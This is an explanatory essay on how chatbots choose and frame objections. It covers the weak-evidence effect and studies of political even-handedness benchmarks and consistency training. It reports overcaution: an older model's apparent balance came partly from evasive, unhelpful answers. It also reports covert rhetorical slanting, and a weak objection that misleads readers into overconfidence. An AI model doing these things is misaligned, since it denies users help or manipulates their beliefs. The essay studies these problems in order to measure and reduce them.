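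In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of a dilemma in which one person's death would save several others, then read an AI's counterargument to their own judgement. In one version 32% reversed their judgement, and in the other 37% did. These large shifts might be due to good arguments, but they could also be due to deference to the AI, so they don't show that the participants reasoned better. They do make it less plausible that AI-written objections have little effect on readers.

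### Stating an objection fairly

Telling a model to "steelman the other side" is an obvious first step. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as a design principle for important tasks but does not test it. A model that follows the instruction can still choose a poor objection and give the best version of it. For example, the objection that wellbeing is hard to measure is weaker than the Repugnant Conclusion, however well it is written.

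A builder can make the model less likely to choose an easy target by having it write the objection before the reply and then leave the objection's wording unchanged. The model should also name a real person or school of thought that holds the objection, which makes it harder to invent an objection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the work of the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, set a good standard for the wording. Critics should restate a position so clearly and fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement. Younis points out that this standard requires critics to be accurate but not to improve the argument.

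A chatbot should call an objection the "strongest" only after comparing it with others. Otherwise, it should write "one objection" or "a common objection". If the objection is minor, the chatbot should say so and mention that critics have more serious ones. The experiments on labels suggest that this would remove much of the undeserved boost to the reader's certainty.

When a reply settles the matter, the chatbot should include it, because leaving it out would make a bad objection look better than it is. The crowding objection, for example, rests on a misunderstanding of the total view, and the chatbot should say so. When specialists still dispute the reply, the chatbot should also include what critics say next. After explaining that intuitions about trillions of people may be unreliable, it could add the example of 100 people and 20,000 people, and say that philosophers still disagree about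 how much such cases prove.

One warning sign is visible only across many answers. A builder can collect questions on which specialists disagree, ask the chatbot to argue each side in separate conversations, and record whether the final sentence of each answer dismisses the objection. If nearly all of them do, whichever side the chatbot is defending, it is raising objections only to dismiss them.

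## What a reader infers when the only objection shown is weak

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best objection to the total view, and it replies only that wellbeing is hard to measure, without answering the objection. The user may still become more confident in the total view, reasoning that a system trained on so much philosophy would have offered a better objection if one existed. That inference is reasonable if the chatbot looked for the best objection. If it didn't, its reply has led the user to a false conclusion, even though wellbeing is hard to measure.

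Psychologists use the term *weak evidence effect* for cases where a weak argument for a conclusion lowers people's belief in it. An objection is an argument that a claim is false, so a weak one can raise people's belief in the claim.

### Working out the inference

In an example with invented figures, a reader starts at even odds on a claim and thinks that a strong objection exists with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. A weak objection is always available, and its content has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.1. If the reader sees only a weak objection, their conclusion should depend on how they think the system chooses which objection to show.

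- Suppose the system always shows a strong objection when there is one. A weak objection then means that no strong one exists. The probability of that is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying by 1/1.1 for the objection itself gives odds of 3.18, and belief rises to 3.18/4.18, or 76%.
- Suppose the system shows a weak objection regardless. Seeing one then reveals nothing about whether a strong one exists, so only the ratio of 1/1.1 counts. The odds become 0.91, and belief falls to 48%.
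- Suppose the reader thinks these two kinds of system are equally likely. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing a weak objection is the average of 0.7 and 1, or 0.85. If it is false, the chance is the average of 0.2 and 1, or 0.6. The ratio is 1.42, the odds after multiplying by 1/1.1 are 1.29, and belief rises to 56%.

A weak objection can backfire even when the reader has little trust in the system. With these numbers, it raises belief whenever the reader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the system always shows a strong objection when it can.

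The worst case is a careless system with a trusting reader. Suppose the system leaves out a strong objection. Seeing it would have lowered the reader's belief to 27%, given the ratio of 0.3/0.8. Someone who takes the weak objection at face value stays at 48%, while someone who assumes a thorough search goes up to 76%. Thinking about how the system chose the objection therefore makes the trusting reader's belief less accurate, because they wrongly assume the search was thorough. Dziuda's model, described earlier, concerns the number of objections shown, but here the weakness of a single objection misleads the reader.

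A weak objection should also make the reader doubt that the system shows strong objections when they exist. In the mixed case, the chance that the system always does so drops from 50% to about 30%. That doubt should be greater in a field like population ethics, where almost every theory faces strong objections. Suppose the probability that a strong objection exists were 0.95 for a false theory and 0.9 for a true one, and the system showed existing strong objections 90% of the time. A weak objection would then raise belief in the theory only to 54%, compared with 70% under the original probabilities. A specialist who sees the measurement objection will mostly conclude that the chatbot did a poor job. A newcomer doesn't know that better objections are so common, and is more likely to take the weak one as evidence for the theory.

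This kind of inference can be rational even when nobody is arguing a case. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives a similar result for science, using a model in which researchers try both weak and strong experiments and are biased only in which results they report. If they report a weak success without a strong one, an observer may reasonably suspect that the strong experiments failed and went unreported, and so become less confident in the hypothesis.

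### The Stick Contest

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested whether people reason this way, using a game in which the strength of each piece of evidence is easy to see. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows what both contestants want.

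The 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge for a different, hidden set. After seeing one contestant's stick, they moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether they thought the average was below or above 5 inches. Some saw strong evidence, such as a 9-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer". Others saw weak evidence, a stick only one inch from the midpoint, on the contestant's side.

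In the first task, 67% of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence backfired with this group. Their average rating after seeing it was 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral and lower numbers mean less belief in the contestant's side. The other 33% expected contestants to hold something back, and their average after weak evidence was 50.1.

Neither group's rating matches an ideal judge's. If every whole-inch length is equally likely, a judge who treats a 6-inch stick as a random draw should put the chance of a "longer" average at about 54%. A judge who is certain the stick is the longest of the five should put that chance at about 3%, because the other four would all have to be nearly as long. People who expected the strongest evidence moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Some of them may have been unsure of their expectation or used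 the slider loosely.

In Barnett and colleagues' model, the judge imagines how a contestant would choose which stick to show. For each stick, the judge works out the degree of belief it would produce in someone who took it at face value, and raises that to a power, β. The chance that the contestant shows the stick is proportional to the result, so the contestant picks at random if β is 0 and always picks the most persuasive stick if β is very large. The judge then applies Bayes' rule to the contestant's choice of this stick, which is the correction Yudkowsky recommended for the coin flips.

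A β of 2.26 fitted the participants best. At that value, a contestant with both a 6-inch and a 9-inch stick would be about twice as likely to show the 9-inch one. In simulations with a very high β, even an 8-inch stick lowered belief in "longer", because it implied that the contestant had no 9-inch stick.

Barnett and colleagues compared this model with older ones in which people treat evidence as favouring the other side if it falls below a minimum standard. Their model did best when it accounted for what each participant had expected. It scored −16.4 and the best rival scored −13.3, on a measure that penalises complexity and where lower is better. Both scores had standard errors above 9, so the model's lead is less convincing than the link between expectations and backfire.

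That link is limited too, because the study measured people's expectations without changing them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were trying. Unlike chatbot users, everyone in the study also played the contestant before playing the judge, which may have prompted them to think about strategy.

### Faint praise from a knowledgeable source

An older experiment did vary the source. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students in Cardiff the university application of James, a fictional pupil who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference saying that he was punctual and did his best to look smart.

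Ratings fell by about half a standard deviation of the change when the reference came from the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his final school years, but didn't reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group first read the teacher's praise of James's mathematical ability, which left his average rating at 77.5. Adding that he was punctual then raised the rating slightly. The students' explanations fit the idea that they were reacting to what the teacher had left out. One wrote, "He left out lots of information about his ability."

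Harris and colleagues explain the fall by counting silence as a possible report. A referee can say that James is good at mathematics, say that he isn't, or say nothing about it. Silence counts against James if the referee would be more likely to stay silent about a bad mathematician than about a good one. This requires a referee who knows how good James is and would want to report good news. The tutor's silence means little because the tutor may not know. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) developed this into a general account of faint praise, in which people draw a conclusion from the absence of critical evidence.

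The 2009 experiment randomly assigned which reference each student read, so it is better evidence than the Stick Contest that the source itself matters. But it was small, and the difference between teacher and tutor reached the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. Students' estimates of how likely the referee was to stay silent correlated moderately with their ratings (r = 0.43).

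A chatbot that offers a weak objection is in much the same position as the teacher if the user believes that it knows the literature and would mention a better objection if it knew one. The user is more likely to believe the second part when the objection comes from a separate AI critic, whose whole job is to find faults, than when it comes from the chatbot that just defended the claim and might be holding back. A weak objection from a critic could therefore strengthen the user's belief in the claim more than the same words would at the end of the original answer, which would be a problem for builders who add critics because they look independent.

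### The rival explanation

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, the psychologists who named the weak evidence effect in 2011, think it has a different cause. Brown University (2011) describes one of their questions, which asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Participants who also read that a Senate-passed bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who read nothing about the credit, even though a separate group rated it as evidence in favour. Fang and Li (2025), in *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, describe the same pattern in a question about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. People who had read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops gave lower estimates.

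The effect also changed how people bet. Before the 2010 congressional elections, participants could take a guaranteed $10 or a gamble that paid $30 if Republicans won the House of Representatives. Some read a piece of mildly good news for the party. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), the news was that the *Denver Post* had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race. Those who read it were less willing to gamble on a Republican win.

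Fernbach and colleagues argue that people given a weak cause think about how it would bring about the outcome and neglect all other causes, while people given no cause think of their own, which are usually better. A reader who half remembers the Repugnant Conclusion might have thought of it if the chatbot had offered no objection, but thinks about measurement instead once the chatbot mentions it.

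Fernbach and colleagues rejected the other explanation, that "the weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence". According to their abstract, which the LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces, the second of their five experiments ruled it out. Several readers of the post disagreed, arguing that people usually give their best evidence for a claim, so lowering one's estimate can be rational. One also pointed out that a $250 credit suggests only token support in Congress, which is a reason to expect fewer electric cars.

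The second objection applies to the tax credit but not to every question in the study. Another scenario asked whether milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date, and some participants learned that the power had been off for 30 minutes. A power cut can hardly make milk last longer, and nobody in the story is arguing that the milk will spoil. Neglect explains this case more naturally, although an experimenter still chose to mention the power cut.

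### What separates the two accounts

The two explanations differ most clearly on the source: if people only neglect other reasons, it shouldn't matter who supplied the weak one or how they chose it. But in the Stick Contest, weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the strongest evidence, and in the faint-praise experiment, weak praise backfired only when the referee knew James's mathematics. Neglect alone doesn't predict either result. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only mechanism, and both could operate in the same reader. To test this directly, researchers could show everyone the same weak stick, tell half of them that a contestant chose it and the other half that a computer drew it at random, and see whether it backfired in both groups.

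The two accounts also differ about who is at risk, which matters to anyone building a balance safeguard. A weak objection can keep readers from thinking of better ones only if they would otherwise have done so, so neglect should mostly affect people who know something about the subject. The inference about missing evidence should mostly affect newcomers who trust the system and can't check it. Asking readers to write down their own objections before they see the chatbot's might reduce neglect, but newcomers need accurate information about how the system chose which objection to show.

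Someone who wants to steer a reader could use either mechanism. Sloman suggested in 2011 that a speaker might undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument, which amounts to using a weak man.

### Labels such as "strongest objection"

Readers can infer from an objection's label how the system chose it. "One objection" implies little, while "Strongest objection" implies that the system searched successfully for the best one, the assumption that produced the rise to 76%. The earlier experiments on labels concerned how sure people felt after resisting an attack. This inference changes the belief itself, without the reader having to refute anything.

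Whether the label misleads depends on how well the system searches. The table shows how confident the same invented reader should be in the claim after seeing a weak objection.

| How often the system shows a strong objection when one exists | Correct belief after a weak objection |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Half the time | 56% |
| 90% of the time | 70% |
| Always | 76% |

A reader who takes "strongest objection" literally ends up 76% confident in the claim, whichever row is true. If the system finds strong objections only half the time, 20 percentage points of that confidence are unearned. If it nearly always finds them, the label is useful, because a failed search by a good searcher is evidence for the claim. A builder should know the system's success rate on questions with known strong objections before using such a label. Phrases like "after an extensive search" or "our expert critic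 found" need the same evidence, since readers also take them to mean that the source is knowledgeable and trying hard.

A reader who thinks the chatbot knows everything will take even the more modest phrase "the best objection I found" to mean the best one that exists. A description of the search and its limits would be more informative, such as "This came from a quick search of introductory sources, and specialists may have stronger objections." A system that knows of a better objection but has no room to explain it should at least name it. In the faint-praise experiment, mentioning James's punctuality did no harm once the teacher had praised his mathematics. Similarly, a reader who has already seen the Repugnant Conclusion has no reason to think the measurement objection is the critics' best.

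If a label states a fixed rule, such as "We add an objection to every answer", readers should infer less from the mere presence of an objection. Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* (2020), studied a related kind of reasoning, in which people discount a sign of quality once they see another cause for it. They based one scenario on the car rental firm Avis, which advertised that it tried harder because it was only number two. The message worked better when participants had read that richer companies could buy more advertising, since the leader's popularity was then weaker evidence of its quality. A known rule similarly explains why an objection is there, but not why it is weak, so the reader may still conclude that the system had nothing better to offer.

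Readers may also draw conclusions from how much a speaker argues. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues had 60 people read text-message conversations in which a character sometimes gave four reasons for an everyday action, such as ordering takeaway. Participants inferred from the unneeded reasons that she had expected disapproval, but the reasons didn't make them think her friend would end up viewing the action less favourably. A long defence against a trivial objection could likewise suggest a controversy that doesn't exist, without necessarily changing what readers believe about the claim.

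None of these experiments used AI answers, so we can only predict that their results apply to chatbots. That prediction could fail if users don't expect a chatbot to search hard for objections. In the Stick Contest, a third of participants didn't expect the strongest evidence even from a contestant with an obvious reason to show it. Some may have thought that a contestant would hold it back to seem fair. *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, 2018) found that communicators do sometimes soften their evidence. Most people playing a journalist chose to quote the only dissenter, even when there were 15 interviewees. Users who have noticed chatbots adding mild caveats to everything may likewise expect objections to be weak, and so infer little from a weak one.

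To test the prediction, a study would need at least four versions of the same answer. One would have no objection, and the other three would have the same weak objection, labelled "one objection", "an objection chosen at random" or "the strongest objection". If readers draw the inference, belief in the claim should be highest when the objection is labelled the strongest. If belief rises by the same amount with all three labels, neglect is the better explanation, and changing the label won't help.

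## Space, order and wording in two-sided AI answers

An answer can describe the best objection accurately and still lean to one side because of how it arranges and words the arguments. The two answers below, each 26 words long, contain the same argument for the total view and the same argument against it.

- Answer A: "Some critics claim that the total view could prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living. However, an extra happy life makes the world better."
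- Answer B: "Some supporters claim that an extra happy life could make the world better. However, the total view prefers a vast population with lives barely worth living."

Answer A reads like a defence of the total view, and Answer B reads like a criticism of it. In both, "some… claim" and "could" make the first argument sound doubtful, and "However" introduces the second as a reply that goes unanswered.

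Hedging the two arguments equally wouldn't fix this. The total view ranks the vast population higher as a matter of arithmetic, so Answer A is wrong to present that ranking as only a claim by critics. Answer B is right to hedge the claim that an extra happy life makes the world better, because philosophers do dispute it.

Researchers have tested for leans like these across thousands of answers, and the results seem to conflict. On one test, several leading models treat opposing sides alike at least 94% of the time. On another, the highest score among leading models is 47%.

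### Opposite requests on the same topic

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes *Paired Prompts*, an automated test that gives a model two requests on the same political topic from opposing perspectives, such as one that favours the Democrats' healthcare policies and one that favours the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine task types, including persuasive essays, assessments of evidence and funny stories.

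An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produces three scores. *Even-handedness* is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side. *Refusals* is the share of answers in which the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. For newer Claude models, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose mainly because the model had become fairer when users asked it for humorous stories arguing a political position or asked it to convince them of one.

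According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that its Claude 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and had a model from another company grade them. Two of the Claude models passed 34 to 36 pairs, but even a model that passed all 36 could still fail about 8% of pairs in general.

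The test does detect strong bias. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on partisan answers, and its score on the test fell from 82.0% as released to 49.8%.

A model could score 100% for even-handedness by writing pairs of completely one-sided essays, provided they were equally good. In Anthropic's 2025 results, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46% of its answers. Omitting them may be fine when a user has asked for a persuasive essay, but a high even-handedness score is therefore only indirect evidence about answers that are supposed to contain both sides.

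The graders' reliability is also uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as Opus 4.1 94% of the time and as GPT-5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The AI graders' high agreement shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could share a blind spot. If two people disagree about 15% of pairs, at least one of them must rate 7.5% or more of the pairs uneven, whereas a score of 97% implies that only 3% are. The human graders may have judged different pairs, so this doesn't prove that the AI graders are too lenient, but it suggests that many people would find more unevenness than the headline scores imply.

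An appendix from Anthropic shows how graders can differ. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better evidence and structure. Claude failed such pairs.

### Emphasis within a single answer

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) tested two-sided answers more directly. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. The models answered each question at several lengths, from 50 words to no limit. The researchers then compared the 6,645 answers with fixed lists of the main arguments on each side, 243 in total, that a professional debater had written for an earlier project.

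*Argument salience* is how much emphasis an answer gives to each argument. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the answers so that the researchers could measure salience in five ways:

- *Coverage* is the share of the listed arguments that the answer asserts.
- *Priority* depends on whether the model keeps an argument when it has to write a shorter answer.
- *Elaboration* is the share of the answer's words that develop an argument. If a 12-word clause expresses two arguments, each gets credit for six words, and hedges don't count.
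- *Position* is which side's argument comes first.
- *Assertion* separates arguments that the answer puts forward from those it raises only to rebut.

Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, or roughly five of the average of about nine per topic. In answers of up to 100 words, models covered 25% to 33%, or two to three arguments. A short answer therefore has to leave out most of the debate, and the researchers could see which arguments each model kept.

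The researchers sorted arguments on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian and an economic scale from left to right. All eight models leaned libertarian and left in coverage, priority and elaboration. On a scale where 0 means no lean, the average for priority was 0.30 towards libertarian arguments and 0.18 towards left-wing ones. For elaboration, the averages were 0.23 and 0.31. The argument lists contain slightly more libertarian and left-wing arguments, so a model that treated every argument alike would have scored 0.04 and 0.06. Only Grok 4 fell slightly below that baseline, and only on economic coverage.

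The first argument in an answer was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social topics and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic ones. The models were also more likely to raise an opening argument only to rebut it when it was authoritarian or right-wing. They did this with 9.6% of authoritarian opening arguments and 2.0% of libertarian ones, and on economic topics with 5.4% of right-wing ones and 2.4% of left-wing ones. Counting only which side goes first would therefore understate the lean.

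Rebuttals strengthened every model's social lean. They had less effect on economic topics, where they slightly weakened the leftward lean of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The economic results are less certain because only nine of the 28 topics had an economic side.

The fixed lists limit what these figures can show. The capital punishment list includes both the claim that the death penalty prevents crime and the claim that it fails to deter it, and both the claim that it saves the state money and the claim that it wastes it. An answer that asserted every argument on the list would contradict itself, so 100% coverage would be a bad target. Where the evidence supports one of two contradictory claims, a good answer should emphasise that claim. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure emphasis, not whether the arguments are sound, so some of the lean could reflect evidence rather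 than bias.

A list can also leave out good arguments. The debater's lists summarise what members of the public wrote about each topic. A similar list on the total view might include crowding but not the Repugnant Conclusion. Mentioning the Repugnant Conclusion would then add nothing to an answer's coverage, even though it is a much more serious objection than crowding, which would count.

### Unequal rhetoric about opposing subjects

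*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines tone and wording more closely. It defines *covert political bias* as treating counterpart subjects from opposing political sides differently without openly taking a position, and lists 38 techniques that can produce it, including false balance. Answers A and B use several of the listed techniques, including hedging one side more heavily, choosing verbs such as "claim" that cast doubt, and introducing a point only to undercut it with "however".

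The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model receives the same request about each subject in a pair, for example to argue that it is bad. Four descriptions (good, bad, right and wrong) and five ways of phrasing the request make 1,000 pairs of requests.

GPT-5.5 reads each pair of answers together and grades it as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A tested model's *Sentiment Consistency* is the average of its grades. Leading models scored from 25.2% (Grok 4.3) to 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast). In one example, a model wrote a long critique of Christianity that blamed the religion and its institutions for a series of harms. When asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed the harms to particular laws, extremist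 movements and patriarchal interpretations.

A model could score well on Sentiment Consistency by being equally evasive about everything, so a second measure, *Helpfulness Consistency*, grades how fully each answer does what the user asked. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, higher than any of the newer models, but only 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency, so much of its apparent balance may have come from caution.

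Scores also depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% on Sentiment Consistency when asked to "argue that" something was good or bad, but 18.0% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was. A builder who tested only one phrasing could reach very different conclusions about this model depending on which one they chose.

### Why the tests give such different scores

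Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's Paired Prompts on several of the same models, so one group's choice of better models can't alone explain the gap between the tests.

| Model | Even-handedness (Paired Prompts) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
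| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These five models rank in the same order in the first two columns, apart from a tie. The two tests may therefore rank models similarly for balance and differ mainly in strictness, though five models are too few to be sure.

Part of the difference comes from how grades are turned into percentages. In Paired Prompts, the grader estimates the probability that a pair is even-handed, and Anthropic passes the pair if the estimate is above 50% and fails it if the estimate is below. If a model's answers leaned slightly one way in all 100 pairs, but the estimate stayed above 50% each time, the model would score 100%. On a three-grade scale where no bias counts as 1, slight bias as a half and frequent bias as 0, the same answers would score 50%. A Sentiment Consistency of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the pairs were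 badly biased.

The tests also measure different things. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers are similarly helpful and well supported. It doesn't require them to match in every detail, and Anthropic notes that models would rarely pass if words such as "although" had to appear in the same place in both. Phan and colleagues give their grader a long list of rhetorical techniques to look for, so it has many more ways to find a difference.

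| | Paired Prompts | Argument salience | Covert bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Opposing requests on one topic | A neutral question | The same request about two opposing subjects |
| What the test measures | Similar depth and quality | Emphasis on each argument | Differences in rhetoric, and helpfulness |
| Main AI grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Standard of comparison | The answer to the opposing request | A fixed list of arguments | The answer about the other subject |

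The choice of grader matters even when the answers and the question stay the same. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Anthropic's method to 12,318 pairs of passages that 11 models had written in 16 languages. The main grader rated 14.5% of pairs uneven. When graders from three developers assessed the same pairs, they rated between 86% and 97% even-handed. The graders agreed more about which topics had problems. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest shares of even-handed pairs, at 60% to 75%, and the unevenness ran in the same direction in every model.

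Phan and colleagues found similar variation. GPT-5.5's Sentiment Consistency was 26.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded it and 41.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. None of the four graders they tried gave any leading model in this comparison more than 45%, so one grader's harshness can't explain the whole gap with Paired Prompts.

The standard of comparison is harder to defend, because paired subjects aren't always equivalent. The list matches Whole Foods, a grocery chain, with Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain, and drug decriminalisation with the war on drugs. A fair writer might find much more to criticise in one subject than in the other, and the test could count that as bias. Paired Prompts has a milder version of this problem, because the evidence for two positions on one topic may not be equally strong.

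In another part of their study, Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model's passages with one another instead of with an outside standard. They had each model write passages for a position, against it and in a neutral style, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation was between passages by the same model in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. One answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model usually leans. This method can't detect a lean that affects all three kinds of passage equally.

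Argument salience is the closest fit for a builder who wants to check two-sided answers, because it measures emphasis within the answer a user would see. The covert-bias test is better for detecting differences in hedging and tone. Paired Prompts is most useful for detecting whether a model helps one side more than the other.

### Training a model to be consistent

Telling a model to be even-handed may only make it more cautious. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's public chatbot. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed.

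Their own remedy, *Political Consistency Training*, rewards a model for balance and helpfulness at the same time. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a political position, policy or figure was, and earned the model a reward for a full answer. The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For those, the procedure worked as follows:

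1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant.
2. Qwen wrote its own answer to the same prompt.
3. Gemini placed this answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two slanted ones. The midpoint earned 4 points, a slight lean 2 and a strong lean 1.
4. Gemini also graded helpfulness. A substantive answer earned 3 points, fence-sitting 1 and a broken answer 0.
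5. The reward was the two numbers multiplied together.

Multiplying the scores meant that the model couldn't do well by being bland. A balanced, substantive answer earned 12 points, a balanced one that avoided the question earned 4, and a substantive one with a slight lean earned 6.

Training raised Qwen's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any leading model in the main comparison. GPT-5.5, not Gemini, graded the final test, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned what Gemini rates highly. With three other graders, the trained model scored between 45.2% and 59.8% on Sentiment Consistency, still higher than every leading model they graded. Its score on Paired Prompts also rose from 82% to 98%.

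The gain on Paired Prompts is especially useful evidence because Anthropic designed that test independently. The main test used the same list of techniques that guided the training, so some of its improvement may come from the model learning what the researchers look for. At 61.5%, the trained model still showed plenty of unequal rhetoric by the researchers' standard.

A larger problem for balance safeguards is that the training rewards the midpoint between two slants. Phan and colleagues intend the method for the contested part of a topic and say it should preserve positions on which there is consensus, but they note that the midpoint may not be the consensus view. If the evidence on a question strongly favors one side, the method could train a model to produce false balance. Builders would need to sort the training questions first and check the slanted answers, since a weak right-wing or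 left-wing example would shift the midpoint.

### How order affects readers

The order of arguments can affect what real people conclude, but it makes no difference to a reader who updates as the earlier tables assume. If that reader starts at even odds, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 and an objection with a ratio of 1/6 lead to odds of 0.5 whichever comes first.

In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell rearranged material from a lawsuit so that each side's case formed a single block. When people received the two blocks back to back and gave their opinion a week later, they favoured the side that had come first. When the blocks were a week apart and people gave their opinion right after the second, they favoured the side that had come last, probably because they had forgotten much of the first. Order made little difference when people received the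 blocks back to back and gave their opinion immediately.

In experiments that Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener published in 1994, the first of two opposing messages had more influence when the topic seemed personally important to participants, and the second had more when it didn't. One explanation is that people who think hard about the first message form an opinion that the second is less likely to change.

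Order can have a larger effect when people don't read everything. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results about two political candidates. Everyone got the same results, but the researchers varied which candidate the top ones favoured. They found that biased rankings could shift voters' preferences by 20% or more. People mostly read the results near the top, so the shift came partly from which arguments they saw. Readers may likewise miss the most serious objection if a chatbot lists it last of eight.

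None of these experiments used AI answers, and reading about a lawsuit takes much longer than reading two sentences. Since a chatbot usually presents both sides together, Miller and Campbell's results suggest that the first argument might gain an advantage only later, which a survey given right after reading would miss. Builders shouldn't assume that going first or going last is always better.

The tests treat position differently. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan regard an earlier argument as more prominent, whereas in Phan and colleagues' list, "however" favours whatever follows it. Answer A opens with the objection, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's position measure would favour the objection, even though the answer reads as a defence of the total view. Their assertion measure might not correct this, because Answer A never rebuts the objection.

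Showing each side first to a random half of users would cancel any average advantage from order, though each user would still see only one arrangement. It wouldn't remove bias in the wording. A builder can test for that by swapping the two arguments and leaving the words around them unchanged. Answer B is Answer A with the arguments swapped this way, apart from the labels "critics" and "supporters" and small changes of grammar. The swap reverses which side the answer seems to favor, so the bias must come from the framing. With a plainer frame, such as "One argument for the total view is… One argument against it is…", the arguments can be swapped without changing which side the answer seems to favor.

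## How looking even-handed makes an answer more persuasive

An objection can also help the side it argues against by making the whole answer look fair. Suppose the chatbot defends the total view, adds that "there are serious arguments on both sides", mentions that wellbeing is hard to measure, and concludes that the total view is probably right. A reader who would have been wary of a plain argument for the total view might accept this one. That would take three steps:

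1. The reader takes the mention of the other side as a sign that the source is honest.
2. The reader therefore examines the rest of the answer less carefully.
3. The lean that remains in the answer changes the reader's belief more than it would have in an openly one-sided answer.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence for the third is the weakest.

### Whether mentioning the other side makes a source look honest

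People trust speakers more when what the speakers say goes against their own interests. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment. They thought the candidate less biased, and found the speech more persuasive, if they believed the candidate's audience had been pro-business rather than pro-environment. Similarly, a 2006 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend found that advertisements seem more credible when they admit a drawback.

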